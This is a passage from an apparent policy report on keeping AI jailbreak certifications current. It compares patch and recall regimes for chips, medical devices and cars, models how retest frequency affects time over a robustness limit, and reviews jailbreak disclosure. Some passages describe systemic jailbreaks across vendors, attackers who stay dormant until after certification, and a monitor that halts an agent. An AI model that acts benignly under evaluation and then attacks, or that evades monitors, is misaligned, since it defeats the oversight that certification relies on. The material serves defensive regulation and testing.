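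EUCC also has a reassessment procedure for when the threats change but the product does not, which fits the example model well. The laboratory that evaluated the product repeats the parts that the new threats could affect and reuses the rest. The certificate holder can request this, and the certification body can start a review itself if it has good reason. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a product that passes keeps its certificate or gets a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Using the same laboratory saves time, but EUCLEAK suggests that a different one should sometimes examine the product.

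A suspended certificate remains valid, but the holder must stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers why, leaving out details that would help attackers. Neither suspension nor withdrawal disables products already in use, so withdrawing the certificate would not have protected anyone carrying an old YubiKey.

Another EUCC rule addresses part of what went wrong in Estonia. If a vulnerability in a chip affects other certified products built on it, the chip maker must tell the holders of those products' certificates. The rule does not require the chip maker to tell the government that bought the cards.

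### FIPS 140: active, historical or revoked

US federal agencies use FIPS 140 to choose cryptographic hardware and software. Under NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*, from February 2017 each validation lasts five years and then moves to a historical list. Agencies should not include a product on that list in new purchases, but they can keep using it in existing systems after weighing the risk (Potter, 2017, *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance*). Revocation is a separate, more serious step, after which the validation no longer counts as evidence of compliance.

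A validation can also lapse because the standard changes. atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2022) quotes NIST's rule that validations under the older FIPS 140-2 would last five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first. A validation issued in September 2023 therefore lasted only three years, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the product.

NIST has a shorter route for revalidating a product after a security fix. A working group that included Thales spent two years developing it, and NIST adopted it in May 2018, according to Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018). An accredited laboratory tests the patched product and submits an update, so the manufacturer does not have to make a full resubmission. The group originally designed the route for vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE database, and NIST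 now also accepts other security-related fixes. Under FIPS 140-2, such an update did not change the expiry date, so a manufacturer could not use a small patch to gain another five years.

### The patched version has no certificate

All three schemes tie the certificate to a particular version. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw therefore creates an uncertified version, while the flawed version keeps its certificate. Customers that must buy certified products may end up with the less secure version. Yubico's advisory listed its older FIPS keys as affected by EUCLEAK and its fixed FIPS keys as unaffected, but the fixed keys were still going through the FIPS process.

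In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), NIST confirms that the patched version of a validated product has no validation, but strongly recommends patching anyway and asks manufacturers to revalidate quickly afterwards. NIST leaves the decision to each agency because it lacks both the information and the authority to decide. This is sensible security advice, but an agency that follows it has to accept a period without a validated product.

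EUCC has a stricter default rule, which requires products sold as certified to be "strictly identical" to the evaluated one. The 2025 amendment gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, and major changes need re-evaluation. But if a manufacturer has its patch procedure certified together with the product, it can release a patch for a critical vulnerability immediately, as long as it submits the patch to the laboratory within five working days. A major change that fixes a less serious vulnerability has to go through the ordinary review.

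Ordinary Common Criteria maintenance helps least because it covers only minor changes. A manufacturer that fixes a serious flaw usually needs a re-evaluation, so it has a reason to describe the fix as minor or the flaw as out of scope.

### A model whose classifiers change every week

These schemes were not designed for a product that changes every week. Common Criteria certification takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Janovsky and colleagues. If a re-evaluation took even 30 days, a developer that updated its classifiers weekly would release four newer versions in that time, and about 260 over a five-year certificate.

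NIST's approach of patching first would keep users safer, but the running version would never match the validated one. The certificate would also describe a version that nobody could use, because the developer of a hosted model replaces the old safeguards for everyone at once. Open-weight models are more like Infineon's chips, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

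If a developer left the classifiers out of the certificate, EUCC's patch rules would require it only to report each classifier update, and the certificate would not change. But the certificate would then cover the model without its classifiers, and that model can be much weaker, as SecureBio found with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Approving planned updates in advance, as the AI Act allows, looks more workable. The developer would specify which tests each update must pass, including known jailbreaks, modified versions of them and harmless requests. An independent tester would check the process at approval and review each update after release. Urgent patches could go out immediately, as they can under EUCC.

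A developer with five working days to submit each weekly update could be releasing the next one just as the tester received the last, so the tester would have to work quickly and automate most of the checks. The 2025 amendment also allows a certification body to treat a collection of minor changes as a major one if their combined effect on security is significant, and 52 classifier updates in a year could easily reach that point. Retraining the main model should probably count as a major change from the start, because it can weaken other protections.

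Approving the process gives users less assurance than testing the version they use. EUCC labels carry a QR code that links to the certificate's current status. An AI developer could publish a similar page showing when an independent tester last checked the safeguards, which version they tested and how many updates the developer has released since.

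## Medical devices and cars: patch deadlines and recalls

Most of the rules described so far set exact deadlines for reports but not for repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also gives manufacturers a set number of days to make repairs. US car safety law sets no repair deadline, but it lets the government seek a recall over a dangerous flaw even when the car meets every safety standard.

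### The FDA's 30-day and 60-day periods

The number of days comes from the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), guidance for devices already on sale or in use. A manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability first decides whether the risk of patient harm is controlled, meaning acceptably low given the existing protections, or uncontrolled. It bases this decision on how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly that could hurt a patient. The guidance says the answer won't always be clear, but still recommends choosing one.

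In one of the guidance's examples, a badly configured database lets outsiders read patients' records but not change them. That risk is controlled because the guidance doesn't count a loss of privacy as patient harm. In another, a password built into an implanted device lets a stranger reprogram it, and that risk is uncontrolled.

When the risk is controlled, a patch is a routine update. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to report it, and the FDA typically doesn't need to review the new software first. When the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix the problem as quickly as possible, and federal rules require it to report the vulnerability to the FDA. However, the agency does not intend to enforce that reporting rule if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

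- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and makes a plan for the fix.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, it distributes a tested fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
- It actively takes part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats, and passes on what it has told customers.

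A manufacturer that misses the 60-day deadline loses this exemption and has to file the report, but the delay is not automatically an offence. Leaving an uncontrolled risk in place is more legally serious, because the FDA may then treat the device as violating the law.

Interim protections can matter as much as the patch. The guidance describes a device that meets its specifications but has a dangerous vulnerability its manufacturer hadn't known about. Within 30 days, the manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. This controls the risk while the manufacturer finishes a patch, which it distributes within 60 days.

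The bargain rewards fast repairs, but it also means the FDA hears less about vulnerabilities that companies handle well. The agency learns of some of them later, because manufacturers of certain high-risk devices must describe vulnerabilities and fixes in an annual report. A regulator that had certified an AI model would probably want to hear about vulnerabilities sooner.

### A binding duty without a number of days

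The 2016 guidance still appears to be current. It retains the 30-day and 60-day periods, although the FDA has added a note telling manufacturers to check a new quality management rule that took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, includes no revision of the 2016 guidance. Guidance from February 2026 on applications for new devices is meant to supplement it, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

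The guidance has never been binding, but Congress has since made patching a legal duty. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, applies to companies seeking permission to sell devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the section's title in the U.S. Code, requires companies to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities "on a reasonably justified regular cycle" and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible out of cycle".

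Neither phrase in the binding rule gives a number of days. For more detail on the duty to patch, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* refers manufacturers to the 2016 guidance, among other documents. That guidance sets fixed deadlines but is not binding.

These duties last for the device's whole lifecycle, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm also warns that companies could face claims under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, over what they tell the government about their compliance.

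The two patching schedules in section 524B would suit AI classifiers fairly well. A developer could include fixes for minor jailbreaks in its regular classifier updates and release fixes for severe ones as soon as they were ready. The regulator would still need a severity scale to distinguish minor jailbreaks from severe ones.

### The pacemaker recall of 2017

In August 2017, Abbott began a voluntary recall of about 465,000 pacemakers to fix security vulnerabilities in their firmware, the software built into the device (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Patients could keep their pacemakers. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the update took about three minutes during a visit to a healthcare provider, and that there were no known reports of patient harm from the vulnerabilities.

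A skilled attacker near a patient could have sent commands to the pacemaker or drained its battery, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). But the update could erase the device's settings or, at worst, stop it from working, so the advisory left the decision to install it to doctors. It also suggested that patients who depend on their pacemakers consider having the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment.

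Some patients could therefore reasonably keep the vulnerable version. Under the FDA guidance, a fix should not introduce more risk than the original vulnerability. A patch for a jailbreak is unlikely to kill anyone directly, but it can stop defenders from getting help, as Moussouris argued about Fable 5. A rule based only on whether the developer had closed the jailbreak would miss that harm.

The recall also shows how a dispute can delay a repair. In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting that St. Jude's share price would fall, published claims about vulnerabilities in the company's devices, according to The Washington Times (2017). St. Jude, which Abbott later bought, contested the claims and sued for defamation. The pacemaker update came a year after the claims were published.

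The report may not have described every vulnerability that Abbott fixed, and the FDA had not yet finalised its 60-day period. But under the guidance, that period starts when the manufacturer learns of the vulnerability, so a manufacturer that rejects a report can argue that the period hasn't started. AI developers could make the same argument about a jailbreak they consider harmless.

### The Jeep recall of 2015

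Two researchers showed in 2015 that they could remotely control many functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) reports that Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles under government pressure. The cars had not failed a federal cybersecurity standard, because none existed for vehicles.

Fiat Chrysler's US business had known about a potential vulnerability for 18 months. According to a chronology it gave the government (FCA US, 2015), an outside security test in January 2014 found an open communications port in the radio. The radio's supplier immediately started work on improvements, and the company began building them into new cars in July 2014. Owners of existing cars had to wait until July 2015 for an update.

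FCA US first planned to offer that update as a product improvement, without a recall. On 21 July 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked for a safety recall. Two days later, a company committee decided that the vulnerability was not legally a defect but agreed to a recall out of caution. *Important Safety Recall*, the company's letter to owners, nevertheless said that FCA had decided that a safety defect existed.

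On 23 July the mobile network provider blocked access to the open port nationwide. This removed the most dangerous part of the problem, the known risk of long-range hacking, much faster than the recall did and without owners doing anything. The full repair needed a USB drive or a visit to a dealer, and progress was slow, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

| Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of recalled vehicles |
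|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

A developer that hosts its own model is in the network provider's position, but one that has released its model's weights is in a worse position than Fiat Chrysler. It may not know who has copies, and the people most likely to misuse the model have the least reason to install a patch.

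### Noncompliance and safety defects

US law gives two grounds for recalling a car. The first is noncompliance, meaning the car fails a federal safety standard. The second is a safety defect, a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not any standard covers it.

| | Noncompliance | Safety defect |
|---|---|---|
| What the government has to show | The car fails a specific standard | The flaw creates an unreasonable risk |
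| What the manufacturer must do | Notify NHTSA and owners, and fix the car for free | The same |
| When selling the car becomes illegal | As soon as the car fails a standard that applies to it | After notice of the defect or a government order |

The ban on selling noncomplying cars does not apply to a person who "had no reason to know, despite exercising reasonable care," that the car did not comply (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*). A manufacturer that tested carefully and missed the problem could therefore have a defence for the cars it had already sold, but it would still have to recall them.

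A manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of learning of a safety defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA's guidance on automated vehicles (2016) warns of civil penalties for manufacturers that fail to report defects. It doesn't suggest penalizing them merely because a defect is found, and it acknowledges that they need not build cars that never fail.

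A problem can count as a defect before it has hurt anyone. Courts have often looked for a significant number of failures, but if the cause of a software hazard is known, NHTSA considers it a defect even if the software has never failed on the road. The agency then asks whether the defect creates an unreasonable future risk. If the possible harm is severe, a very small number of expected injuries can be enough.

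In an earlier draft, NHTSA (2016) applied this reasoning directly to hacking. It listed five factors for deciding whether a cybersecurity vulnerability is a safety defect: how long ago someone discovered it, how much expertise an attacker needs, how widely people know how the system works, how long the opportunity for an attack lasts, and what equipment the attack requires. The final version left these factors out after commenters asked for further review, but NHTSA maintained that its authority covers cybersecurity.

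Several of the factors resemble the axes that Anthropic later proposed for jailbreaks. The age of the vulnerability is a useful addition, because a developer that has known about a jailbreak for six months has less excuse than one that learned of it yesterday. But the draft did not weight the factors or set a threshold, so a manufacturer could not have calculated in advance whether it had to recall a car.

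When deciding whether a car has a defect, NHTSA also counts failures caused by reasonably foreseeable owner abuse, such as poor maintenance. Jailbreaking is foreseeable, but a driver who skips an oil change is a poor comparison for a customer who deliberately uses a model to attack someone else. A law on AI defects would need to cover deliberate misuse explicitly.

### Recalls that happen over the air

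Car manufacturers can now fix some problems by sending software to the car, but NHTSA still treats those fixes as recalls. In September 2021, Tesla updated its Autopilot driver-assistance system to recognise parked emergency vehicles better. According to Fortune (2021), NHTSA told the company that an online update must come with a recall notice if it mitigates an unreasonable safety risk.

In May 2026, Tesla issued a recall affecting 218,868 cars even though the repair was already complete. A software version had left the rearview camera image blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. The delay did not comply with a federal standard on rear visibility.

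Tesla began sending out a fix on 11 April and filed its report with NHTSA on 4 May. By then, 99.92% of the cars had the new software, according to TFLcar's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 219,000 Cars for Delayed Rearview Camera Images* (2026), which leaves about 175 cars without it. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims that might be related, but no accidents or injuries.

The legal process continued anyway. In its letter to Tesla, *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026), NHTSA says it expects the company to notify owners by mail in July. The agency also requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, and reminds Tesla that selling a noncomplying car is illegal.

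Five years of reports on a nearly finished repair seem excessive, but the notice itself is worthwhile. Without it, a manufacturer could quietly fix one dangerous problem after another without the regulator or the public seeing the pattern. The report came 23 days after the fix began, which suggests that a reporting deadline leaves some room for delay if it starts only when the manufacturer concludes that its product is defective or breaks a standard.

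### UN Regulation 155: certifying the manufacturer's process

In the EU, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, an approval authority certifies how a car manufacturer manages cybersecurity. The manufacturer must show that it can find risks during design, test its protections, monitor for new attacks after sale, and respond to them within a reasonable time. The certificate lasts at most three years, and each vehicle type also needs its own approval.

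The manufacturer must report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the protections no longer work, the authority can require a remedy. If the manufacturer's reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which can also put its vehicle type approvals at risk.

A software update or a new attack would not automatically invalidate this kind of certificate. But the regulation does not define a reasonable time in days, and an annual report could reach the authority many months after a serious jailbreak. A good process also does not guarantee a robust product, as the testing of GPT-5.6 showed.

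### The example model under the two US approaches

Suppose the example model has the same timeline as under the copied EU rule, with a report on 5 July and a classifier update on 20 July that leaves modified versions above the 1% limit. The table shows what the developer would be expected to do under a rule copied from the FDA's bargain, and what it would have to do under one copied from US defect recalls if it concluded on 6 July that the jailbreak was a safety defect.

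| Date | 30/60-day bargain | Defect recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Both periods start | The developer has to investigate |
| 6 July | The developer assesses the risk as uncontrolled | The five working days start |
| 13 July | Nothing is due | The notice to the regulator is due |
| 20 July | The fix is incomplete if 1% is the acceptable level | Every user has the update, but the regulator may reject it as incomplete |
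| 4 August | The customer notice, interim protections and plan are due | Work on the modified versions continues |
| 3 September | A fix that also covers the modified versions is due | There is no fixed date for finishing the repair |

Unlike the EU's reporting deadlines, the bargain's second deadline usefully requires the developer to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A partial patch would not satisfy it. If the developer could not get the modified versions below 1% by 3 September, it could restrict the riskiest features or limit them to known customers, provided this made the remaining risk acceptable.

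Notifying customers makes less sense for jailbreaks than for pacemakers. Patients and hospitals can use a warning to protect themselves, but a jailbreak's victims may never have used the model, and some customers may be attackers. A rule for AI could instead require the developer to notify the regulator, other developers whose models might have the same weakness, and likely targets such as banks. The information-sharing organisations in the FDA's bargain would be a reasonable starting point for distributing these warnings.

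Deadlines for individual jailbreaks also work poorly when testers keep finding new ones. Suppose testers report a serious jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer fixes each one 60 days after the report. The developer would meet every deadline, but after the first two months, about two known jailbreaks would always still work. A regulator would have to check the number of unfixed jailbreaks as well as the age of each.

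Under a defect recall, the developer would notify the regulator and fix the model, but users would have nothing to return. Counting repaired copies would be pointless for a hosted model, because the figure would jump from zero to 100% on 20 July. The progress reports could instead give the success rates of the original technique and of new variants chosen by an independent tester. The reports should probably stop when the developer retires the model, which could easily happen before the first annual report was due.

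The sales ban would be the most disruptive part. A car dealer can hold back unrepaired cars while existing owners keep driving theirs, but a hosted model has no unsold stock. If the ban covered only new customers, it would do little to stop attackers who already had accounts. If each new answer counted as a sale, the developer would have to take the model offline from the 13 July notice until at least 20 July, and possibly until it had dealt with the modified versions too.

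## How often to retest and how long to allow for a patch

Most of the rules in the previous sections call for a new assessment on a fixed date or after the maker changes the product, and a new jailbreak is neither. The table compares what starts a new assessment under each set of rules, and what starts and stops the time allowed for a fix.

| Rules | Date | Product change | New attack | Patch clock starts | Patch clock stops |
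|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Assessor's report every 6 months | Substantial modification | Not by itself | Commerce gives notice of a catastrophic risk | Fix; length unspecified |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None | Substantial modification | Regular testing only | Manufacturer learns of the vulnerability | Fix "without delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 4 or 5 years, where a certificate exists | Substantial modification | Not by itself | Authority demands a correction | Correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days |
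| EU code of practice | Every 6 months, with exceptions | If it undermines the safety case | If it undermines the safety case | Developer learns of the grounds for an update | Updated report in a "reasonable" time |
| China's 2025 standard | None | Important model update | No | Provider finds a safety problem | Prompt correction |
| EUCC | At most 5 years, unless the authority approves more | Major change | Yes, on request or for good reason | Holder learns of a possible vulnerability | Fix or loss of certificate; no fixed period |
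| FDA guidance | None | Seldom for a routine patch | Manufacturer assesses the risk | Manufacturer learns of the vulnerability | Tested fix within 60 days |
| US car recalls | None | None | Manufacturer investigates | Manufacturer decides there is a defect | Free repair; no fixed date |
| UN Regulation 155 | At most 3 years | Not automatically | Authority can require a remedy | Manufacturer detects an attack | Response in a "reasonable" time |

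Only EUCC and the EU code clearly provide for reassessing an unchanged product because attackers have learned something new. The FDA guidance and the AI Act are the only ones that give a number of days for the repair, and the periods start at very different points. If someone reported a jailbreak on 1 March, a developer would need a fix by 30 April to meet the FDA guidance's deadline. The AI Act's 15 working days might not have started by then, because the authority has to evaluate the system first.

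### A simple model of time over the limit

Suppose serious new attacks arrive at random, one every two months on average. Each one puts the model over its robustness limit until the developer patches the model. The developer learns of attacks only through scheduled retests, and each retest finds every attack that has appeared since the previous retest. A patch takes half a month and always works. These assumptions are invented, but they let us compare retest schedules.

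If attacks arrive at a rate of λ per month, the chance that none arrives in a period of w months is e^(−λw). Here λ is 0.5. Let T be the number of months between retests and D the number of months a patch takes. At any moment, the model is within its limit only if no attack has arrived since the last retest whose patches are finished. That retest took place between D and D + T months ago, with every point in that range equally likely. Averaging e^(−λw) over the range gives the share of time the model is within its limit:

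e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With yearly retests, T is 12 and D is 0.5, so the model is within its limit for 0.779 × 0.166, or about 13%, of the time and over it for the other 87%. With quarterly retests, T is 3 and the model is over its limit about 60% of the time.

A reporting channel removes the wait for the next retest. If the developer detects each attack within 3 days and patches it in another 14, each attack works for 17 days, or 0.56 months. The model is within its limit whenever no attack has arrived in the last 0.56 months. The probability of that is e^(−0.5 × 0.56), or about 76%, so the model is over its limit about 24% of the time.

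| How the developer learns of attacks | Time to patch | Share of time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retest | Half a month | 87% |
| Quarterly retest | Half a month | 60% |
| Quarterly retest | 2 days | 50% |
| Monthly retest | Half a month | 39% |
| Reporting channel, 3 days | 60 days | 64% |
| Reporting channel, 3 days | 14 days | 24% |
| Reporting channel, 3 days | 7 days | 15% |

Fast patching does little good if detection is slow. A developer that patches in two days but tests only every quarter is still over the limit half the time. A good reporting channel also helps little if the developer then takes all 60 days of an FDA-style deadline to patch.

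The rate at which serious attacks arrive matters at least as much, and it probably varies a lot between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken under the same conditions. AISI did break GPT-5.6, but with better access. If serious attacks arrived once a week, a model would be over its limit 91% of the time even with the 17-day response, so it would need better safeguards more than a shorter deadline.

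### If attacks cluster or patches fail

Jailbreaks may well appear in clusters, because one new method can produce several. CNAS describes an automated method that AISI developed in February 2026 as the start of an era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover.

Suppose attacks arrive three at a time, with six months between groups on average, so that the total number stays the same. If the developer can patch all three together in 14 days, the share of time over the limit falls from 24% to 9%, because the periods over the limit overlap. If its team has to patch them one after another, each group takes 45 days to clear and the share is about 22%. So clustering is mainly a problem for a developer without spare capacity.

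Time over the limit is also only a rough guide to harm. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites research on 18 software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before they were disclosed. Attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a day's delay could do far more damage after a jailbreak becomes public than while only its finder knows about it.

Failed patches are a bigger problem for the 24% figure. When a reporting channel is running, the share of time over the limit depends on how long an attack keeps working on average, including any variants that survive the patch. If a quarter of patches fail and nobody notices for 100 days, each attack needs an average of one and a third rounds of patching. The average time an attack keeps working then rises from 17 days to 55, and the time over the limit rises to about 59%. This cancels nearly all the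 benefit over quarterly retests.

A delay of 100 days is plausible for ordinary software. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel were discovered after 50 to 200 days. Jailbreak testers might notice sooner, but a developer can avoid waiting for them by testing every patch against variants straight away. If it does this and spends another 14 days on each failure, the average is about 22 days and the model is over its limit 30% of the time.

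Because the average patch time matters, a regulator should be wary of developers that report only the median. A developer that fixes nine jailbreaks in ten in 7 days and leaves the tenth open for a year has a median of 7 days, but in this model it would be over the limit more than half the time.

### Somewhere to report

The 3-day detection time assumes that people who find jailbreaks can tell the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these people often can't. Both work in AI safety, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release.

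They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without an NDA and tell other affected developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

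According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI, which is better connected, finds that developers listen but dispute severity, set their own timelines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers may also avoid acknowledging a report because a record of it could later help someone sue them. A patch deadline that starts when the developer acknowledges a jailbreak would give them another reason to avoid doing so.

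Google has objected that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The 2024 experiments on rapid response support this claim, although AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that Google is partly right about lasting fixes. A developer that needs longer to fix a jailbreak still benefits from hearing about it early.

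### One jailbreak, several developers

Reporting gets harder when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described one jailbreak that affected services from eight companies and another that affected services from seven. The centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988.

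It notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days' notice. If patch deadlines had run from notification, the companies would have had three different due dates for the same problem, and attackers could have moved to whichever service patched last.

The notice says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but its vendor list contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The list gives no patch dates, so an outsider can't tell how long any of the jailbreaks kept working.

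Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. To improve reporting, they built an open-source tool that turns one submission into a standard report for several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The tool asks for details that developers say they need, such as the model version and whether the reporter used an app or a direct connection.

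According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go into the CERT Coordination Center's existing system, where experts review them and arrange disclosure if warranted. This could give every affected developer the same start date for the patch period, recorded by someone other than the developers. But FLARE-AI was still a demo when it launched in July 2026, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, said it delivered reports to only a few organisations.

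Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse to take in jailbreaks, grade them, notify all affected developers and the government at once, and publish how long each model took to fix. These figures would help a regulator choose a deadline, since almost nobody outside the companies knows how long patches take.

### An agreed severity and a finished patch

A single patch deadline for every jailbreak would be too long for the most severe and needlessly strict for the rest. A regulator could set deadlines by severity, but developers currently grade reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria. This may be changing. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared rating system in November.

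Anthropic's draft severity scale sets no deadlines for its levels. Assessors can raise a jailbreak's severity when no quick fix exists, so shorter deadlines for higher levels could leave the least time for the jailbreaks that take longest to patch. In those cases, the deadline should apply to an interim measure, such as restricting the affected feature, with more time allowed for the patch itself.

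Deadlines for software vulnerabilities normally depend on severity. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and to 45 for others. But software makers often miss such deadlines. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study in which 26.4% of vulnerabilities remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure.

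Reporting deadlines can also be too short. In slides for NIST's May workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against timelines that don't allow thorough analysis. The Forum has an interest in longer deadlines because its members would have to meet them, but the dispute over Fable 5 shows how little people may know about a jailbreak on its first day. Staged reports, like those the Cyber Resilience Act requires, would solve most of this problem.

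The patch period also needs a clear end point, which the adapted EU rule's independent retest against jailbreak variants would provide. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise requires someone other than the team that made the fix to verify it when the failure is high-consequence.

### What a finite test can't guarantee

A stricter approval test cannot replace retesting and patching after release. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who starts attacking only after certification.

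The proof assumes that the attacker can see when certification happens and keeps access afterwards. It also assumes that the certificate cannot be revoked, that nobody inspects the system after certification, and that the attacker can avoid changing the system's behaviour during the test. The assessor therefore sees the same evidence whether or not there is an attacker, and has to certify in both cases or neither.

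Suppose an unattacked system has at least a 1 − γ chance of being certified, and certification allows H further uninspected tasks. If attacks raise the rate of harmful events from p to v, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ). In the example model, p is 0.3% and v is 30%, so with 1,000 uninspected attempts and a 95% chance of certification, the attacker gets at least 282 extra harmful answers on average. A larger sample or a better statistical test doesn't reduce this minimum if the chance of certifying an unattacked system stays the same.

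Singh tested the idea on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 runs passed certification. When the attacker became active afterwards, it caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none in the 191 valid tasks where it stayed inactive. Hiding the certification date gave only limited protection. During the assessment, an AI attacker that received only unreliable clues estimated, on average, a 7% chance that certification had already happened. Afterwards, its average estimate was 74%.

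The assumptions fit jailbreaks fairly well. An attacker can hide a jailbreak from the approval test just by keeping it private, which takes no skill. Developers also usually announce a release, so the attacker knows when to start. A regulator can most easily change the assumption that nobody checks the model again after approval.

Singh also tested a monitor that permanently stops the agent when violations become too frequent. It cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current reading. Part of this improvement came from stopping the agent, which completed only about half as many tasks. Permanently withdrawing a widely used chatbot would be a serious loss for its users. The monitor also needs reliable records of which attacks succeeded, which developers often lack for jailbreaks.

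Other certification proposals avoid the problem by leaving out attackers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certificates tied to a published failure rate and a defined range of inputs, so a retest on the same terms clearly confirms or invalidates the certificate. But the method measures random failures and explicitly excludes malicious attacks, so it couldn't certify a limit on jailbreaks.

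### Proposals for reassessment after an event

Several proposals combine scheduled reviews with reassessment after specific events. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends occasional in-depth reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Jailbreak resistance seems to belong in the last group, because it can change even when the model doesn't.

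*R-BED* gives each piece of evidence a review date and a list of events that would invalidate it. For the highest-risk systems, it suggests monthly retests of safeguards and an authorisation that lasts at most 90 days, though it presents these numbers as illustrative. Under the simple model's assumptions, an AI model with monthly retests alone would still be over its limit 39% of the time.

The list of events that trigger a retest also needs careful wording. The default rules in *R-BED* respond to changes in the system, such as a new model, tool or permission, so a regulator using the framework would have to list new jailbreaks separately. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes certificates that expire and that an authority can suspend after new information, such as serious incidents, model drift or regulatory changes. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody might not count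 as a serious incident. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, likewise attribute outdated evidence to changes in the data, the model or the conditions of use.

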